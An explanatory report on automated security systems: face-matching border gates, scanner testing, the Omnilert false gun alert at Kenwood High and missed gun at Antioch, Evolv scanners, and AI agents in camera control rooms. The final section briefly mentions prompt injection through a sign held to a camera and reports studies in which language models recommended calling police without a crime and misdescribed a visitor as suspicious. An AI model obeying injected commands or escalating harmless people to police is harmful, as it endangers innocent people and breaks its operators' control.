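Face-matching software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. The operator sets a threshold, and the gate opens only for scores above it. A false match is when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a false rejection is when two photographs of the same person score below it, perhaps because the passport photo is nine years old. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false rejections.

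Suppose a million travellers use a set of gates and 100 of them carry someone else's passport. The error rates in this table are invented, but they show the trade-off:

| Threshold | False match rate | False rejection rate | Impostors the gates admit | Genuine travellers the gates reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 0.2% | 1 | about 2,000 |
| Middle | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1 | about 5,000 |
| High | 0.001% | 2% | 0.001 | about 20,000 |

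The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-matching software from companies around the world and keeps its results up to date. When NIST sets the threshold so that only one in a million comparisons between different people produces a false match, the best algorithms reject well under 1% of genuine pairs of visa and border photographs. Real gates usually do worse, because people move, wear hats and stand in bad light.

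A false match rate also rests on the assumption that impostors are random strangers. In practice, an impostor may be the owner's twin, or may borrow or buy a passport whose owner looks like them. The rate also varies between groups. In a 2019 study, NIST's Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka found that many algorithms had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others. With most of the algorithms, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia. False rejection rates varied much less. A single threshold can therefore protect some passport holders much less than others, without their noticing.

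The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent, has tested its own systems on volunteers. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) gives an overall accuracy above 99%, with the lowest rate, 98%, for volunteers who identified themselves as Black. That difference of about one percentage point could mean that the group's failure rate is twice the average, 2% instead of 1%. The tests were too small to be conclusive about such gaps. The department designed them to detect differences of five percentage points or more, according to ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech*.

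The weak point in the Touchless ID prototype was finding the face in the picture, which software must do before it can compare faces. It succeeded only 88–97% of the time. TSA added a way to take the photo manually while it evaluated other algorithms. This takes a few extra seconds at a staffed desk, but at a gate it requires a staff member whom the gate was meant to free for other work.

Matching faces is also harder at Newark's gates than at Charlotte's. A passenger with a driving licence needs one comparison, between the face and the licence. TSA says Touchless ID compares the live face with a gallery of stored photographs. An intruder therefore needs to resemble only any one person in the gallery. If the gallery held 2,000 people and each comparison had a one in 100,000 chance of a false match, the intruder's chance of matching somebody would be about 2%. To reduce that to 0.1%, the operator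 would need a threshold that gave one false match in two million comparisons. A smaller gallery also lowers the risk, which is a good reason to load only the people due to fly that day.

When a gate rejects a traveller, an officer compares them with their photograph, a step the table leaves out. People are surprisingly bad at this. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White, Richard Kemp and colleagues asked Australian passport-issuing officers to compare photos with the people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else, and in a further test they did no better than students. At that rate, 14 of the 100 impostors in the example would get through at the desk, compared with an average of 0.1 at a gate set to the middle threshold. A stricter threshold would not fix this, because it would send more genuine travellers to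 the desk. Impostors would then be a smaller share of the people there and probably easier to miss. Border officers can ask questions and inspect the document, so they should do better than the test suggests, but the desk may well still be an easier route for an impostor than the gate.

### Scanners that pass every morning

A laboratory test shows how a machine performed on the day it was tested, but ECAC's results for European equipment have no expiry date. GAO reported a similar gap in the US in December 2019. TSA certifies each type of scanner before buying it, and its officers regularly calibrate the machines at airports, but GAO found that neither procedure ensures that a scanner still detects what it should.

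To calibrate the machines that look for explosives in checked bags, an officer runs a manufacturer's kit of objects with different densities through the scanner and checks that they appear correctly on the monitor. This confirms that the machine works in a basic sense, but it doesn't measure how often the machine would recognise a small quantity of a particular explosive. Sherman told Congress that a scanner can pass calibration after its detection has degraded.

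In 2015 and 2016, the Department of Homeland Security tested a sample of two types of device that airports had been using: explosives trace detectors, which analyse residue from a swab, and bottled-liquid scanners. Some of each type no longer met the requirements. TSA officials blamed inadequate maintenance and said that they had since introduced better controls. The published account doesn't give the number of failures, so it's unclear how common the problem was.

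Officers were present and had not prevented the fault, because a trace detector that misses explosives displays the same clear result as one that correctly finds nothing, and the officer holding the swab can't tell the difference. Removing the officer therefore loses little protection against this kind of fault. The protection has to come from testing, but TSA had practical objections to the obvious test, which uses live explosives. It can't set off alarms with live explosives in a terminal, and although it could take a trace detector to a laboratory, it could hardly move an installed body scanner there.

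One alternative is to measure image quality. If a laboratory has established how sharp an image must be for the software to find explosives, airport technicians can check the sharpness without using explosives. GAO accepts this method for CT scanners provided that TSA links the measurements to laboratory tests with live explosives and determines the image quality below which detection gets worse. Without that link, the measurements would only check the scanner's calibration, though in more detail.

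TSA agreed to develop a process, and its April 2020 policy requires an initial review within 6 to 12 months of a technology's first use, followed by later reviews. By May 2023, TSA had reported on two initial reviews and one later review, and had developed a kit for testing the image quality of body scanners. GAO called this notable progress but kept its recommendations open in October 2023. It still had concerns about the test data and found no specific plans for measuring the detection performance of body scanners and CT machines. TSA said that limited resources would probably delay reviews of the rest of its equipment.

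Identity gates need the same treatment. A dirty lens or a new lamp above the queue could raise false rejections, and staff would soon hear about it from passengers. A software change that raised false matches would stop fewer people, so complaints wouldn't reveal it. TSA could find that fault by regularly sending testers through with other people's documents, but because false matches are rare, it would need hundreds of attempts to learn much.

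### Britain's passport gates

The UK has relied on automated gates for much longer and at a larger scale. By 2024 it had more than 270 gates at 15 air and rail ports. British and EU citizens can use them, along with travellers from several other countries, including the US, Australia and Japan. The traveller puts a passport on a reader, and the gate's software compares the photograph stored in the passport's chip with a live picture. It also checks the traveller's details against government watchlists. If any step fails, the gate stays closed and the traveller goes to an officer.

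A UK Border Force officer supervises a bank of gates remotely from a monitoring desk, but is only a few metres away and can still walk over. The job is very different from checking passports. If one officer watched five gates and each took 15 seconds per traveller, someone would pass every three seconds. That is too fast to carefully compare every face a second time, so the officer mostly deals with alerts and looks for anything odd.

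A child travelling with a trafficker may have a genuine passport and a face that matches it. An officer at a desk can see that the child is frightened and ask questions, which a passport gate cannot do (automated interviews of travellers are a separate technology). At the gates, noticing the child depends on someone in the hall having time to look.

In a report that the government released in February 2024, David Neal, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that managing passengers distracted officers from monitoring the gates, and that some officers left their posts to deal with other things. At times this left the border unprotected. The inspectors' observations show that the gates could go on admitting people while the supervision that was part of the safety case had lapsed, but not how many travellers went through unwatched or whether any of them should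 have been stopped.

Trains have long had a device that applies the brakes if the driver stops responding. The gates lack an equivalent, which could close a bank of gates when the monitoring officer logged out or failed to acknowledge a prompt. Queues would build up every time an officer went to help someone, and managers under pressure would look for ways around the device. But the queues would at least reveal a shortage of staff that is otherwise invisible.

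### When every gate stops at once

On the night of Friday 26 May 2023, at the start of a holiday weekend, a technical fault shut down the gates across the country. Officers checked passports by hand, some passengers queued for hours, and the gates returned to normal only on Saturday evening. The gates failed again on 7 May 2024. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the border, said that engineers had detected a network problem at 7.44 pm and that a contingency plan was running within six minutes. The gates came back shortly after midnight.

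In both cases the gates failed closed, and travellers had to see an officer. This is the right fallback for a border if there are enough officers. Five gates taking 15 seconds per person can handle 1,200 people an hour. An officer who needed 30 seconds per person could handle 120, so replacing the five gates would take ten officers instead of one. No border agency keeps nine officers in reserve for each bank of gates. In practice, officers must either let long queues form or check people more quickly, and a hall packed with tired families puts pressure on them to do quicker checks.

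The Home Office said in 2024 that border security had not been compromised at any point. That may be true, but the department did not explain in its statement how officers searched watchlists during a network failure or whether they completed every check. Officers can compare a face with a passport by eye, but they need the watchlist to know whom the police are looking for. A fallback that depends on the same network as the gates can't fully replace them when that network fails. To cover such a failure, officers need a recent offline copy of the watchlist and some way to record whom they admitted, so that they can repeat the search later.

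As more travellers use the gates, officers spend less time examining passports and may get worse at it, even though they have to do it quickly when the gates fail. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over the routine work that keeps people skilled, then returns the work to them when conditions are difficult. Regular shifts at a staffed desk are a remedy, but they use some of the labour the gates were meant to save.

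### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Research on this problem began with radar operators. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. In a two-hour session, they missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. The jumps were no harder to see than before, so the difficulty was in continuing to watch for something that rarely happened.

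A machine that is nearly always right is also difficult to monitor, because the observer has good reason to look elsewhere. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with a simulated flight task. Participants flew the aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch the faults it missed. They caught about a third of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. But when monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of them, even with constant reliability.

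That last result is relevant to Neal's findings because the officers at the gates had other duties, and people with other duties monitor automation badly. It suggests giving the monitoring and the crowd control to different people. The experiment can't show how well that would work at an airport, because its sessions were short and its automatic system failed far more often than passport gates admit impostors. Mackworth's results suggest that even an officer with no other duties would need to change places about every half hour.

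Managers can do more to keep officers alert by giving them something to find than by telling them to concentrate harder, which is unlikely to achieve much. Airports already project false weapons onto X-ray images, and Border Force could send testers through the gates with passports that don't belong to them. It could also use these tests to measure how many impostors get past both the gate and the officer. The testers would have to look fairly similar to the people in the passports, because the gate would stop nearly everyone else before the officer had anything to notice.

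## Camera and scanner detection of guns in US schools

American schools use software to look for guns in two main ways. Some use it to search security camera footage for guns in plain view. Others use it in scanners at the entrance to look for weapons in bags or under clothing. An airport can hold a bag or traveller while someone checks an alarm, but a person flagged by a school camera is free to walk away, and the people who respond may be armed police.

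In October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, drew their guns on four students because of an alert from gun-detection software. Officials had cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. Nine months earlier, the same company's software did not raise an alarm before a student opened fire in a Nashville school.

### From the camera to the police

Omnilert, a Virginia company, makes the software that both districts used and says that more than 600 schools have it. The software examines footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that resemble firearms and estimates how likely each one is to be a threat (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). If the estimate is above a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and either discard it or forward it to the school district.

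Baltimore County introduced the system in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by the following spring. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that the district's trained safety staff review each alert and either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it. Nobody is supposed to take further action after a cancellation. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

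Two sets of people therefore review what the software flags before the police are called, and they discard almost all of it. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At those rates, if the software flagged 10,000 objects, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

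The four students have since sued, and their complaint describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that the inspector general did not classify that many as false, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The software is working correctly when it flags a realistic toy gun, even if nobody needs to call the police. But very few of the alerts were emergencies, however many were justified, so students' safety depended on the cancellations taking effect.

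According to the complaint, the software gave a 90% probability that the Kenwood image showed a gun. If such scores were true probabilities, about nine in ten alerts with that score would involve a real gun. That seems unlikely in a county where fewer than one in 100 forwarded alerts needed the police. The score probably measures how much the object looks like a gun, without accounting for how rarely students carry one.

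### The stop at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School while they waited for a ride home from football practice. At 7.04 pm, Omnilert sent an alert about an object in Allen's hand. By 7.06, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a county police official had reviewed the images and cancelled the alert.

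At 7.17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so the resource officer called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7.23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, recounts the stop as the students describe it in their complaint. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapons, and one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away. The boys, who are Black, had feared that one false move could get them killed. About a month later, Allen's grandfather, Lamont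 Davis, told The Baltimore Banner that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where it had happened.

### What triggered the alert

The inspector general and Omnilert explained the alert differently. The inspector general attributed it to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen was holding something near his hip or pocket, at a slight angle, and it extended just past his fingers. The object's reflective surface also contributed, according to Matthews. An Omnilert spokesperson put more weight on the bag, saying it looked like a gun because of the lighting on it and other issues with the image. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that it looked like a gun.

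Both explanations could be partly right, but they would require different fixes. If shiny packaging was the main cause, Omnilert could retrain the software on thousands of pictures of snack bags. If the cause was the way Allen held his hand, a phone or a set of keys might have had the same effect. That would be much harder to fix, because people hold many harmless things much as they would hold a gun.

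Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. That is a fair description of a system that relies on people to catch the software's mistakes, but Omnilert's own staff were the first to review this alert, and they passed it on.

The inspector general found no bias in the system, reasoning that the software considers only a moving object and not a person's race or gender. Davis, who was not persuaded, says in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* that he thinks the system would raise a false alarm about a Black person walking a dog on school property, but not about a white woman doing the same. He also told The Banner he doubted the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white.

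The inspector general's reasoning does not really answer Davis. Face-matching software generally isn't given anyone's race either, yet NIST found much higher false match rates for some groups than for others. A gun detector could make more mistakes about students with dark skin if, for example, it has trouble distinguishing a dark object from a dark hand in poor light. Testers could check this by having people with different skin tones hold the same objects in front of the same cameras. A single incident can't show whether the detector has this problem, and no test of the software could answer Davis's question about the principal.

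*AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) cites research showing that large urban schools with more low-income and minority students use surveillance technology disproportionately. Those students would face more false alarms even if the software had the same error rate for every group. This is less of a concern within Baltimore County, where every school has the system.

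### Why the cancellation failed

In the human check at Kenwood, three people looked at a doubtful image and reached the right answer within two minutes. But cancelling the alert only sent a second message and did not remove the first from recipients' phones.

Fifteen people had received it, five from the school system and ten from the county police. The principal got a text message, followed its link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone screen could cause someone to overlook the cancellation. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact the safety staff and speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

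The mistake then spread outside Omnilert's system. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, says on its lawsuit page, *Omnilert*, that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert, which wouldn't change if someone cancelled the alert. The uncertainty was also lost, because the software had flagged an object but the first officer received a report of a person with a weapon. The inspector general warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, WMAR reports.

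The inspector general also found little evidence of training. Investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. The district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and given no individual training.

The principal departed from the procedure, which required administrators to work directly with the district's safety staff. But a principal who believes that a student has a gun and can't reach the safety office has a good reason to call the police. A procedure that depends on nobody overlooking a text message will eventually fail. The district had received thousands of alerts. If 2,000 of them each went to 12 people who had no part in the decision, someone had 24,000 chances to miss a cancellation and raise the alarm. Even at an error rate of one in 24,000, the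 district could expect about one incident like Kenwood.

A reasonable argument for alerting many people is that somebody will act on a real gun even if the reviewers are busy or asleep. Omnilert could keep most of that benefit by alerting the reviewers first, and everyone else only if the reviewers don't respond within two minutes. At Kenwood the reviewers responded within that time, so the principal would not have received an alert.

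### Changes to the design

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had retrained all administrators in November 2025. The students' lawyers also want police to change how they dispatch officers. The table matches these proposals, and some others that follow from the incident, to the steps that failed.

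| What went wrong | Design change | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen people received an alert that the district had not yet reviewed | Alert the reviewers first, and others only if the reviewers validate the alert or do not respond | Extends the inspector general's recommendation |
| The cancellation was a separate message | Show the alert's current status in the app, on top of the image | Extends the inspector general's recommendation |
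| A screenshot outlasted the alert | Mark every image with the time and an instruction to check its status | Follows from the incident |
| Officers set out without anyone checking the status | Log cancellations automatically in the dispatch system, and have dispatchers check them | Students' lawyers |
| The arriving officers had a report of a person with a weapon | Tell officers when a call began with an AI alert | Students' lawyers |
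| One person could revive a cancelled alert | Require the designated reviewers to agree first | Students' lawyers |

The check by dispatchers is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it comes last and works however the alert reached the police. At Kenwood, the alert had been cancelled 11 minutes before the principal raised the alarm. Requiring the reviewers to agree is riskier, since they may have cancelled an alert about a real gun. That rule should apply to people relying on the same image, but not to a witness who has seen a weapon. Training is the weakest remedy, because it leaves the confusing messages in place and depends on people reading them more carefully.

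A school can also choose a response that does less harm if the alert is false. In November 2025, Omnilert reportedly triggered a false gun alert at Parkville High, another school in the county, which led to students being moved, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250*. Moving students away from a possible gun is disruptive, but it protects them if the gun is real, and nobody has a weapon pointed at them if it isn't.

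The four Kenwood students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using this or similar software until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's charge that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That seems too strong, because district staff used a protocol to identify the false alert. The protocol's weakness was that other people who had seen the image did not have to follow the staff's decision.

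### The missed gun at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded others and then killed himself. The school's cameras ran Omnilert's software, for which the district had agreed to pay $1 million over two years. The software did not detect the student's handgun. It did respond to the police who arrived afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville*.

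In Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*, Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, says that the gun "was not visible" because of where the shooter and the weapon were, so the software had not failed to recognise it. Sean Braisted, a spokesperson for the school district, also blamed the location and the position of the cameras. But according to a later lawsuit, Braisted also said that the shooter was not close enough for an accurate reading. That explanation is slightly different, because a distant gun may be in the picture but too small for the software to recognise.

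A gun is harder to detect from farther away because it takes up fewer of the camera's pixels. If a camera has a 90-degree view and produces an image 1,920 pixels wide, the image covers a scene ten metres wide at a distance of five metres. An 18-centimetre handgun seen from the side is then about 35 pixels long. At 20 metres, the same gun is about nine pixels long and hard to tell from a phone.

A company can report an excellent detection rate for guns in clear view even when the rate for a whole building is poor. The system can warn of a shooting only if a camera has a clear view of the gun before the first shot, the software flags it, and reviewers confirm the alert. For example, if only 40% of attackers' guns are in clear view of a camera before the first shot, the software flags 95% of those, and reviewers confirm 95% of the alerts, the detection rate for the building would be 36% (0.40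 × 0.95 × 0.95). Perfect software would raise it only to 38%. Better camera coverage would help more, but a camera can't show a gun that is still in a backpack.

The alarm must also come early enough for someone to act on it. Schachter argues in *It flagged a bag of chips. It missed the gun* that no camera could have saved Corea Escalante in the four seconds it had. The reviewers at Kenwood needed up to two minutes. Human review protects students from false alarms, but it is far too slow to stop an attacker who draws a gun and fires at once. An alarm might still help other classrooms lock their doors sooner.

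The software has a better chance when someone carries a gun openly for several minutes, perhaps in a car park. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions an AI detection system in one district that identified six real firearms. Baltimore County officials have described cases in which Omnilert helped to prevent "bad outcomes", but they have not given details in public. Finding six guns is a benefit, but the detection rate also depends on how many guns the system missed, which is usually unknown.

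In May 2026, Antonyous Henin, who was injured in the Antioch shooting, sued Omnilert and System Integrations, the company that installed the system. According to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, Henin's lawyers point out that Omnilert had advertised detection "before a shot is fired". They allege that after the shooting, Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning about false alerts.

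In Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), the lawyer Timothy Pastore suggests that failure to warn may be the most consequential claim. Even if the software worked as designed, Omnilert could be liable for not telling schools how much it depended on camera placement, lighting and distance. In assurance terms, Henin accuses the company of selling a system without disclosing its operating domain. The claim against System Integrations concerns how it set up and positioned the cameras, so the case may also help decide who is responsible when a product works but does not cover the building it is installed in. The changes to the website may not help Henin much, because American courts generally do not accept later safety improvements as proof of liability. Neither company has been found liable.

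### Evolv's walk-through scanners

Days after the Antioch shooting, the Nashville district installed scanners from another company, Evolv, at the school, and it later approved weapons detection for all its high schools. People walk between two pillars without stopping, while sensors and software are meant to distinguish weapons from phones and keys. If the scanner raises an alarm, a guard checks a screen that marks the suspicious area on an image of the person, then searches that area. Unlike a camera, a scanner can find a hidden gun, but only if someone carries the gun through it.

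Unlike airports, schools have no secure area where detectors run from opening to closing, the school-safety consultant Kenneth Trump told Education Week (2026). In April 2024, a student walked through metal detectors at a Dallas school and shot a classmate later that day, which school police blamed on human error. A year later, another student shot and wounded four people at the same school after a classmate let him in through a locked side door, so a more sensitive detector at the main entrance would have made no difference.

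In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Evolv of deceptive marketing about its scanners' accuracy. Evolv had promoted the scanners as able to find weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. According to Gizmodo, the FTC pointed to a school district in Utica, New York, where a scanner missed a knife that was then used to stab a student in October 2022. To make its scanners more sensitive after that, the district had to accept twice the rate of false alarms.

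Evolv settled the case under an order that bars it from making unsupported claims about how well its scanners detect weapons, ignore harmless items or compare with metal detectors. It also had to let some school customers cancel their contracts. The order sets no minimum detection rate, so Evolv could sell a poor scanner and still comply if it described the scanner accurately.

In a seven-month trial at Jacobi Medical Center, a public hospital in New York, more than 85% of alerts were false and another 14% involved law enforcement officers. Less than 1% could have involved anyone else carrying a weapon.

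The city's 2024 subway trial also used Evolv's scanners, which gave 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, or about 4.3%. At that rate, a school of 1,500 students would have about 65 false alarms every morning. If each search took one minute, the searches would take more than an hour of staff time, and most of the students would arrive within the same half hour. The rate could well be higher in a school, where nearly everyone carries a laptop or a metal water bottle. Guards who repeatedly find only laptops may start to let students through without searching them.

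### Testing before and after purchase

American schools often adopt AI surveillance without evidence that it is reliable, according to Ray and Boitey, who reported in August 2026 that there were still calls for independent validation. European airports, by contrast, can use software in place of a screener only if it meets a government standard.

The existing independent tests are limited. In 2023 the National Urban Security Technology Laboratory, a federal laboratory, evaluated ZeroEyes software, which also detects guns on camera footage. Gizmodo reports that the evaluators doubted the software could work without high-quality images and complained that the company had not given them data on its accuracy. Philadelphia's transit agency ended its contract with ZeroEyes the following March because the software had failed to integrate with the agency's cameras.

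A university centre for sports security tested Evolv's scanner, but the public version of its report omitted some of the results. The BBC later revealed that the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. The true miss rate is uncertain with so few attempts, but a school would have wanted to know the result before signing a multi-year contract.

Regulation may not fill the gap soon. In January 2026 the Baltimore City Council, which is separate from the county's, held a hearing on how well Evolv and Omnilert work. The Kansas City Defender quotes Councilman Mark Conway complaining that federal enforcement agencies such as the FTC had become hollow while the administration was trying to restrain states from regulating AI.

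A school district could measure the detection rate in its own buildings without waiting for a national scheme. After hours, and with the police informed, testers could carry dummy guns along 60 routes that an attacker might take, keeping some in a bag until the last moment. If the cameras led to a timely alarm on 20 routes, the detection rate would be about 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 46%. The reviewers could then deliberately cancel a few alerts and see whether anyone still tried to send the police.

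## AI agents that sort alarms and question travellers

The gun detectors in American schools look for one kind of object, and people decide how to respond to each alert. AI agents can take over some of those decisions. Security companies sell agents that sort the alarms in camera control rooms, and a few can speak to an intruder or call the police. At borders, the EU has tested an automated interviewer that scored travellers' honesty, although it predates today's language models.

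### How an agent differs from a detector

A fixed detector scores an image for each object on a list its makers chose in advance. An agent built on a language model, or on a vision-language model that also takes images, works from instructions in ordinary words. A site manager could tell it to report anyone who climbs the fence at night, except the maintenance crew. The agent interprets the scene, chooses a next step and can act through other systems, such as a loudspeaker, a door lock or a phone line.

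*Thinking with Cameras* (2026) describes a research model that controls a surveillance camera. Given a question and the current picture, the model moves or zooms the camera, receives a new picture, and repeats this several times before answering. Zooming in could help it identify a distant handgun only nine pixels long, which a fixed detector cannot identify reliably. But while the camera is zoomed in, it does not cover the rest of the scene.

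A control-room agent's flexibility makes it harder to test than a detector. ECAC can test one version of a detector on a set of bags, but an agent's behaviour also depends on the instructions each site writes. Outsiders may be able to instruct the agent through prompt injection, which Security Management's *Risk vs. Reward* describes as hiding commands in the data an agent reads. For a camera agent, that data might include a sign held up to the lens.

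These products are new. Leo Levit of ONVIF, a standards body for security equipment, said in February that the industry was between proof of concept and real deployment (Pao, 2026, *AI agents in security*).

### One alarm in a control room

icetana AI's *AI Security Agents* describes a system in which the company's basic software raises an event when, for example, a camera behind a warehouse picks up a person at two in the morning. An agent called Triage compares the event with criteria that the site has set and, if it meets them, passes it to an operator with a written explanation. Another agent, Relay, can send the details to a guard elsewhere on the site.

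According to icetana AI's *AI Security Agents for CCTV Monitoring*, Triage does not escalate an event that doesn't meet the criteria. The company promises an explanation for every escalation but mentions none for dismissals. Explanations would be more useful for dismissals, because an operator can see whether an escalated event deserved attention but may never look at a dismissed one. A stored reason for each dismissal would at least let a supervisor check some of them.

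icetana AI says that decisions stay with its customers' operators. Verkada, another security company, goes further. Its software can play a recorded message telling an intruder to leave. If the person stays, a newer system can compose its own warning, perhaps mentioning the person's backpack and spray paint, and then set off an alarm or notify the police, Verkada's representatives told Security Management.

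Some independent evidence shows how models make this kind of decision, though it is old. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, Gemini and Claude real home-security videos and asked whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether to call the police. All three sometimes recommended calling the police even when they had answered that no crime was happening. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reproduces a case in which GPT-4 first described someone standing near a door and reading papers but, when asked about the police, described someone lingering suspiciously and looking through another person's mail. Human annotators saw a visitor waiting for someone to answer the door.

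Today's models are much better, so they may not make this mistake. But the experiment is still a good example of how to test a control-room agent, because it checks what the agent would do as well as what it sees.

### The case for delegation

In October 2025, thieves took crown jewels worth more than $100 million from the Louvre in under seven minutes. Security Management reports that a camera recorded the break-in, but the control room had too few screens to show every feed. Guards took up to eight minutes to switch to the right feed, and the police arrived 30 seconds after the thieves had fled. The head of the official investigation said a slightly faster alert and a window that resisted longer would have been enough.

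The claim that AI could have stopped the theft has some merit, though many of the people who made it sell AI. People get worse at spotting rare events within half an hour of starting to watch, and many sites have far more cameras than staff. The alternative to an agent is often a feed that nobody is watching, so even an agent that missed three in ten intruders would be an improvement.

icetana AI says that one operator using Triage can monitor up to 2,000 cameras. It gives no detection rate with this figure, so the claim is about workload and not about safety. Suppose each camera raises one event a day, and two of the 2,000 events are real. If Triage sorts 97% of both real and harmless events correctly, the operator sees about 62 events a day instead of 2,000, and about two of them are real.

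That is a large saving, but the agent would also dismiss a real event about once every 17 days. If supervisors checked a random 5% of dismissals, they would find only about one of these mistakes a year. Staged intrusions would reveal the problem sooner, much as airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The site would also lack a good fallback if the agent failed, because one operator can't watch 2,000 cameras.

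### Right once and right every time

The 97% in that example is about what the best models now score on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right.

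If mistakes were random, a model with 97% accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The actual figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on certain questions. In a control room, the model might handle most camera views correctly but make the same mistake every night on a few, perhaps those with a half-hidden doorway. Average accuracy would hide this pattern, so a site needs to test each camera view separately.

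Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Partly hidden objects also caused repeated errors. A camera agent faces all of these problems constantly, and more time to reason may not help much. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its score for consistent answers from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

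Letting a model take several steps before it answers fixes some visual errors but not others. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), an agent loop reduced the cases in which models misidentified an object, person or role from 181 to 147. Cases in which models mistook things that overlapped in the picture for things lined up in space fell only from 102 to 101. A passer-by whose hand overlaps a metal pole in the background could cause that sort of error.

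Checking one model's answer with another gives limited protection, because different models tend to fail on the same question. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Asking the same model again helps only with mistakes that vary between runs, which accounted for about half of the shortfall in consistency.

The choice of model matters even more. The small, fast models that Kelly and colleagues tested gave consistent answers to only 19% to 57% of the question families. A site might still choose a small model so that it can run on the site's own hardware. Pao reports that the industry increasingly prefers to run agents on site. This keeps sensitive video private, but powerful servers are expensive and the chips inside cameras can do only limited processing.

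Models probably fail less often in ordinary use than on the exam, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Individual human testers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on one try, and the researchers did not test people's consistency. But people did best on visual questions, where the models did worst. A control room could therefore send cases with a crowded or obstructed view to its human operators, even when the agent is confident.

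An agent also makes several decisions about each alarm, and an early mistake can make the later decisions wrong. If an alarm requires four decisions and the agent gets each one right 97% of the time, it gets all four right only 89% of the time. Security Management suggests that these compounding errors may be the biggest risk of using agents.

### When each agent has its own job

Splitting the work among several agents creates another problem, because each may assume that the overall result is someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of them on the same tasks. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No solution could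 do both, so the finished software showed which goal the agents had put first.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, software built by a nine-agent team detected sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the same model's team did only three points worse than the single agent. A team that does well on one task may therefore do badly on another.

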